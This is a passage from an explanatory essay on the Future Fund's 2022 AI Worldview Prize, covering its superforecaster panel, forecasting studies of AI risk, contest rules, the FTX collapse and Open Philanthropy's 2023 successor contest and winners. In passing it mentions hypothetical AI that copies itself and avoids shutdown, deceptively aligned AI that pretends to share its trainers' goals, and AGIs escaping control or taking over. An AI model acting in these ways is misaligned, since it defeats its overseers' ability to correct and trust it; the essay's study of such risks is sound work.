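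The superforecaster panel protected authors whose essays the fund read and wrongly rejected. It could not veto a prize the fund gave to a bad essay. It also did not help unknown authors whose essays nobody had upvoted or nominated, because it depended on the same kind of attention as the fund did. If the panel thought an author deserved $1.5 million, the author was still sure of only $200,000. Even that was not quite certain, because the fund promised to pay what the panel recommended but kept final discretion over every prize, and did not explain what would happen if the two conflicted.

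### A shift from 1% to 4%

The fund's only example of someone the panel might reward was an entrant who "sufficiently shifted the superforecasters' credences", but the fund did not define a sufficient shift. If an essay moved a panellist's estimate of misalignment risk from 1% to 4%, it would multiply the odds by 4.1, whereas the fund's own move from 15% to 35% would multiply them by 3.1. If Beckstead had found the argument equally strong, he would have gone from 15% to 42% and the author would have won at least $500,000. But the panellist would still be below even the fund's lower threshold of 7%, and getting from 1% to 35% would take an odds factor of 53 (own calculations). The author would therefore win if the panel judged the strength of the argument, but not if it applied the fund's thresholds as written.

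The two-world formula, which measures how much a change of credence is worth to a funder, gives a third answer, valuing the panellist's shift at 0.026. That is well below the 0.12 for Beckstead's move to 35% but close to the 0.03 for his move to 7% (own calculation). Either of Beckstead's moves would have earned $500,000.

Sceptical essays raise a different difficulty, because a panellist who already puts the risk at 1% will hardly move after reading one. If the panel had rewarded only shifts in its own credences, it would have favoured pessimistic essays over sceptical ones, even though the fund wanted to reassure people who doubted that it would ever admit to overestimating the danger. The superforecasters could have avoided this by asking how far each essay *should* move somebody who starts at 15%. The rules allowed this, since they gave the shift in the superforecasters' own credences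 only as an example.

### Where superforecasters started

Good Judgment's superforecasters turned out to hold views close to those of the panellist in this example. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes their review of the report Beckstead had relied on. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them also AI experts, first worked alone. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 0.3%, though one put it at 15% and another at 0.000002%. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. In May 2023 the median of everyone's latest forecasts was 1%, compared with 5% in Carlsmith's original report.

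The reviewers also gave a probability for each of his premises, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's original | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
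| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5% and 25% respectively (own calculations). The superforecasters were therefore more inclined than Carlsmith to expect powerful AI that is hard to align, but they thought disaster very unlikely to follow. An entrant trying to alarm them would have gained little by arguing that alignment is difficult, and would have had to explain how an expensive accident becomes a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record gives no special authority.

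The same project included questions very close to the contest's own. So did a survey by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records that Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and a third forecaster had started:

| | Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | AGI by 2043 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 6% | 12% | 60% |
| Samotsvety, 11 members | 38% | 32% | 73% |

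The choice of panellists could easily have mattered more than any essay they read. On the first question, Good Judgment's group was already below the fund's lower threshold, and Samotsvety was above the upper one. Individual forecasts within Samotsvety ranged from 4% to 98%. The group had closer ties to effective altruism than one chosen only for its forecasting records would have had, but the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining still gave a combined forecast of 23%.

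The Future Fund started the review of Carlsmith's report in 2022, and Good Judgment collected the first estimates in September, the month the contest opened. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding under a $231,000 contract. The review is the closest available evidence of the contest's panel, but its forecasters were assessing Carlsmith's report, not contest entries. Beckstead and his colleagues named no judges when they announced the prizes, and his later note about FTX's bankruptcy does not mention the panel. It is unclear whether Good Judgment ever appointed a panel.

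### How far arguments moved them

The Forecasting Research Institute was already testing whether superforecasters change their minds about AI. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. The tournament offered money for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on the long-range questions it rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say.

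*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) suggests that superforecasters did influence one another. The spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the few AI experts grew by 35%. A panel of superforecasters might therefore have come to agree on a verdict without any essay changing its members' views much.

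Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 in a survey after the tournament, which used almost the same definition of AGI as the contest. Good Judgment's group had a much higher figure, 40%, in May 2023. During the tournament, superforecasters had put the median date for "advanced AI", which had to pass a long Turing test and several other tests, at 2060. A panellist's starting point would therefore have depended a good deal on the wording of the question. Hadshar notes in a companion post that, assuming AGI by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%, compared with 7% among AI experts.

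Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled hastily written notes, teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that often took more than a week. Another had wanted live calls to discuss the disagreements. A polished essay would have been easier to follow than those notes, but the fund mentioned talking to authors only as part of its own judging, so the superforecasters might never have talked to them.

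The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2 (own calculation), whereas the fund's smaller prize for raising the estimate of misalignment risk required a factor of 3.1. A panellist would also have spent much less time on an essay than the sceptics spent on the project.

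These results are group medians, and an unusually good essay might have done better. But the sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and doubted long chains of reasoning about the future. They expected to respond more to real demonstrations, such as AI systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Beckstead had asked for deductive arguments in the style of analytic philosophy, so an essay written to suit him could have been the kind that the panel discounted.

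Superforecasters have since come to expect more of AI as it has advanced. In the first survey of a later panel study, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, their most common view was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth survey, it was that AI would be the technology of the century.

Carlsmith was not easy to persuade either, and moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters after their review. Their written arguments had not convinced him, he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-term questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He did accept that he had to lower his estimate a little, since he would have raised it or grown more confident if theirs had been higher. He also suspected that good forecasters' main advantage might be how they weigh considerations, which is hard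 to put into an argument. If Beckstead had reacted the same way, a panel award would have paid the author without changing the fund's grants much.

### The record on AI forecasts

Beckstead and colleagues called the superforecasters "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people", but noted that their proven record covered only shorter-term events. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, about 10% of the things they call 10% likely happen. The tournament gives some evidence that superforecasters are impartial, in the sense of being distant from the fund's own circle. About 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts.

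Their calibration on AI looks worse. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 tournament questions that had been resolved by the middle of that year. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

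| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes all depended on rapid progress in the same technology, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. But that mistake is the most important one for a panel judging essays about when AGI will arrive, and in 2022 it would probably have made the panel too hard on an essay that argued for early dates.

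Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good argument for pooling a panel's estimates. The fund had not said how many judges there would be or how they would combine their views.

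The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Even with a panel chosen for the best records, Good Judgment would have had no way to tell whether someone who put misalignment risk at 1% was a better judge of it than someone who put it at 38%.

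## Who could enter, the deadline, and what became of the entries

Entrants needed no academic post or publishing record, but they had to be over 18 or have a parent's consent, and they could not work for the FTX Foundation or organise the contest. Entries had to be original work first published after the announcement. Authors could post them on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum with the tag "Future Fund worldview prize". They could also publish elsewhere, such as on a blog, and submit a form to the fund, which would post a copy or a link on the Effective Altruism Forum.

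Winners paid their own taxes and had to make sure their country allowed them to accept the money. The fund could reprint a winning essay without paying, under a non-exclusive licence.

Beckstead answered some practical questions in the comments. One person could enter several essays on different topics. David Johnston, who planned a series of about five posts, could enter them together if a final post linked to the rest. Early entries had no formal advantage, though Beckstead thought a good exchange in the comments could make an essay more convincing. Nobody from the fund answered Geoffrey Miller, who asked which version the judges would read if an author revised an essay after criticism, and whether a new version of an essay from before 23 September was eligible.

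The fund probably widened the submission rule in the first few days. On 24 September Beckstead asked readers why the contest might fail, and listed as one possible reason that it accepted only posts on the three forums. Later that day a commenter called Leon_Lang complained about this restriction, pointing out that some people might not want to enter publicly or be associated with those communities. The announcement now has one form for work published elsewhere and another for private entries. It doesn't record the change, so the evidence for it is these comments.

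### Essays too dangerous to publish

Beckstead and colleagues would not reward an essay if they believed that publishing it had done more harm than good, however far it moved their probabilities. To limit information hazards (true information that could do harm if published), they asked people not to publish very concrete proposals for building AGI, or anything close to one. Anyone unsure could ask the moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong for feedback on a draft. Those who felt strongly that their analysis should stay private could send it through the private form.

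Grant Fleming objected on 30 September that this rule could exclude one of the better arguments for late AGI, which is that more data and computing power will not be enough because today's neural networks lack some critical component. If researchers are ignoring that component or think it intractable, AGI will take longer than the fund expects. An author making this argument would have to explain what the component is and why it matters, which the fund could reasonably call an information hazard.

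Fleming got no reply, but the private form addresses part of his objection, since an author could have named the component without publishing it. A private essay would have been at a disadvantage in the contest, though, because it couldn't attract the votes and comments the fund relied on to find promising entries, and it was unlikely to become the canonical reference on anything. No contest rule could change the fact that identifying the missing component well enough to convince a funder would itself bring the field closer to AGI, and publishing the essay would bring it closer still.

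### Three months to write

The contest opened on 23 September 2022 and was due to close on 23 December. The fund could change the rules until 7 October. After that, it could only clarify them where they were unclear or had "wacky unintended results". Some important clarifications came late. Beckstead did not rule on the comfortable but mediocre future until 19 October, or on the AI-designed virus until 1 November.

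A commenter called Linch thought the contest would be more likely to change the fund's mind if it ran for six months or a year. Most people have jobs or courses, and even those who can take a month off need time to arrange it. Some ideas also need months to develop, even if they take few hours of work. Linch thought three months suited people who already had a counterargument in mind or an unfinished draft, but was too short to discover the best counterarguments if those were still confused or did not exist yet. Linch gave this explanation less than a 50% chance of being right but thought it more likely than the others on offer. Peter Wildeford suggested that the fund commit to running the contest again the next year if nobody won the largest prizes.

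The most successful early entry fits Linch's description. Less than five days after the announcement, porby posted "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon". In a comment on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), porby said that the essay was extremely unlikely to have existed without a prize or some other payment, and that writing it had displaced a week of work unrelated to AI. The prize therefore led to a new essay, but the essay set out a view that porby already held.

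### The collapse and the essays already posted

The Future Fund team resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the deadline. Beckstead added a note to the announcement in a personal capacity, saying it now seemed "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". He advised entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy would run in 2023. On 11 November David Johnston posted part of his planned work on LessWrong with "[aborted WIP]" in the title.

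Other people kept posting. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists 43 posts with the contest's tag, including six published after the collapse, one of them in June 2023. The tag is only a rough guide to who entered, because at least one tagged post is older than the contest and so was ineligible, and some are commentary on the contest.

The best-known entries took opposite sides. Porby expected AGI soon, with a median date of around 2030. Jacob Cannell also argued for shorter timelines, and Steven Byrnes asked what it would take to defend the world against AGIs that had escaped control. Katja Grace collected counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI. LessWrong also lists an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess". They posted it on 22 November, after the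 original prize money was gone.

These five essays scored between 134 and 373 points on LessWrong. No other tagged post scored more than 26, the median was 2, and 17 had negative scores (own count). Grace's essay scored highest, so LessWrong's readers did reward scepticism about the danger of AI, but they were much less receptive to scepticism about its arrival. Before the contest's deadline, no post whose title argued that AGI was distant or impossible got more than 7 points. Poor arguments may explain this as well as bias does, but scores also depended on the site. "Why some people believe in AGI, but I don't", by cveres, got −15 on LessWrong, while EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) shows 13 for the same essay. Porby's essay scored 339 on LessWrong and 14 on the EA Forum, so a judge looking for highly upvoted entries would have found different ones on each site.

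Beckstead did discuss at least one entry with its author. Trevor Klee, who said he could use the money for his pharmaceutical work, submitted *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril* through the form, and the fund reposted it on 5 November. Klee argued that a public accident or military involvement would probably stop AGI from arriving by 2043, and that Beckstead's 20% should fall below 2%. A reader who worked for the FTX Foundation, but not for the Future Fund, replied that such an incident would have to be about 95% likely and cut the remaining chance of AGI by about 95%. Klee agreed. Both figures would have to be about 92% to reach the contest's 3% threshold in this way (own calculation).

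Klee had not expected to win, mainly because he found the fund's way of thinking alien and did not understand how anybody could put an exact probability on AGI by 2043. Beckstead compared this to valuing a start-up with no revenue, such as the fusion company Helion. An investor cannot make the reasoning fully reproducible, he said, but would still buy at some prices and sell at others. Klee asked why the fund did not hire 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months to give the forecasts a firmer basis, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Beckstead replied that he would have organised this if he thought it could work.

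Klee also said that he would have written the essay for nothing, or for a much smaller prize, which is the opposite of porby's experience. Beckstead thought that if the fund learned no more during the three-month contest than in an ordinary three months, that would be evidence that people had not needed a prize to motivate them. FTX collapsed before he could make the comparison.

### Open Philanthropy's contest in 2023

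Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced on 21 November that it would run its own contest, with a smaller prize pool and different judges. It did not want the work people had already done to go to waste. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, confirmed in December that anything published since the Future Fund's announcement would be eligible.

Dan Oblinger, a commenter, objected to the rule, shared by both contests, that entries had to be new work. He thought there were perhaps ten qualified people with ideas about AI safety for every one with full-time funding, and that part-time researchers needed to share their ideas and get feedback over long periods. He proposed excluding only material that had already won a prize. That would have helped part-time researchers, but it would also have let people win money for arguments the judges had already read.

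*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The total was less than half of one of the Future Fund's $500,000 prizes. Entrants had until 31 May 2023, a little over eight months after the Future Fund's announcement. That was within the range Linch had recommended, but for more than half of that time nobody knew the prizes or the detailed rules.

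Open Philanthropy kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and catastrophe after AGI, and dropped the one about 2100. It also replaced Beckstead's credences with those of an anonymous panel of its own staff. The panellists' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same figures as the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds. Their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that made a strong case for a 20% chance of catastrophe could have moved some panellists up and others down, and earned credit for both. The same essay would have moved Beckstead only from 15% to 20%, well short of a threshold.

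An essay could inform a panellist in three ways:

- It could change their central estimate.
- It could change the shape of their probability distribution, which might affect strategy even if the central estimate stayed the same.
- It could clarify a concept or identify a crux, and so show what research would be worth doing next.

The last two would have addressed some of the complaints about the Future Fund's thresholds, including Johnston's point that two people can assign the same probability for reasons with very different practical consequences.

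Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) required judges to give each essay up to 10 points for uncovering considerations that changed their beliefs about AGI's arrival or its dangers, and up to 10 for clarifying the underlying concepts. Changed beliefs counted for 67% of the total and clarity for 33%. An essay with 5 points for changing beliefs and 10 for clarity would have scored 6.65, almost the same as the 6.7 for an essay with 10 and 0 (own calculation). The rules did not specify how many points a change in belief of a given size should earn.

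One or two judges first checked whether each submission was a good-faith entry, without knowing who had written it. An entry had to be at least 500 words long, answer the question, engage with the relevant academic literature and not be written by AI. Up to four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. This process guaranteed even unknown authors at least one reader, which the Future Fund had refused to promise. The judges expected to find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with and might give them fewer points.

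David Thorstad again asked for outside judges. He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on the panel, and that Open Philanthropy held strong and unusual views about AI. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style. He and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided that outsiders could not easily represent Open Philanthropy's point of view. That is a reasonable answer for a contest meant to inform its own sponsor, but it leaves the risk that the judges would miss such a point.

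### The winners

The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these six on 29 September:

| Prize | Authors | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | "AGI and the EMH" | Whether financial markets expect transformative AI within 30 years; the authors say they don't |
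| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" | Whether human evolution suggests that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" | AI that pretends to share its trainers' goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | "AGI Catastrophe and Takeover" | Starting estimates of the risk, based on comparable kinds of event |
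| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe" | AI trained to copy human behaviour |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | "'Dissolving' AI Risk" | How uncertainty about each input affects an estimate of the risk |

Bates's essay is the only one of the six in the Future Fund's tag lists. He had posted it on the EA Forum as Froolow on 18 October 2022, and it scored 111 points. Freitas-Groff's essay also seems to have begun with the earlier contest. Within three hours of the announcement, a commenter called zdgroff was looking for collaborators to gather reference classes for extinction and takeover by AGI. None of the five highest-scoring posts on LessWrong won anything, though their authors may not have entered them.

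Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essayist won, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

The judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, and sometimes valued a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft did not say which arguments had changed anyone's mind. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, he replied that its staff held a range of opinions, and that the six essays together had not changed even the judges' views very much. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, since the contest was meant to find the best challenges to its views.

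His answer seems inconsistent with a scoring rule that gave two-thirds of the weight to changing judges' beliefs. But the scores only ranked the essays against one another, and six prizes were available however much the best ones changed the judges' minds.
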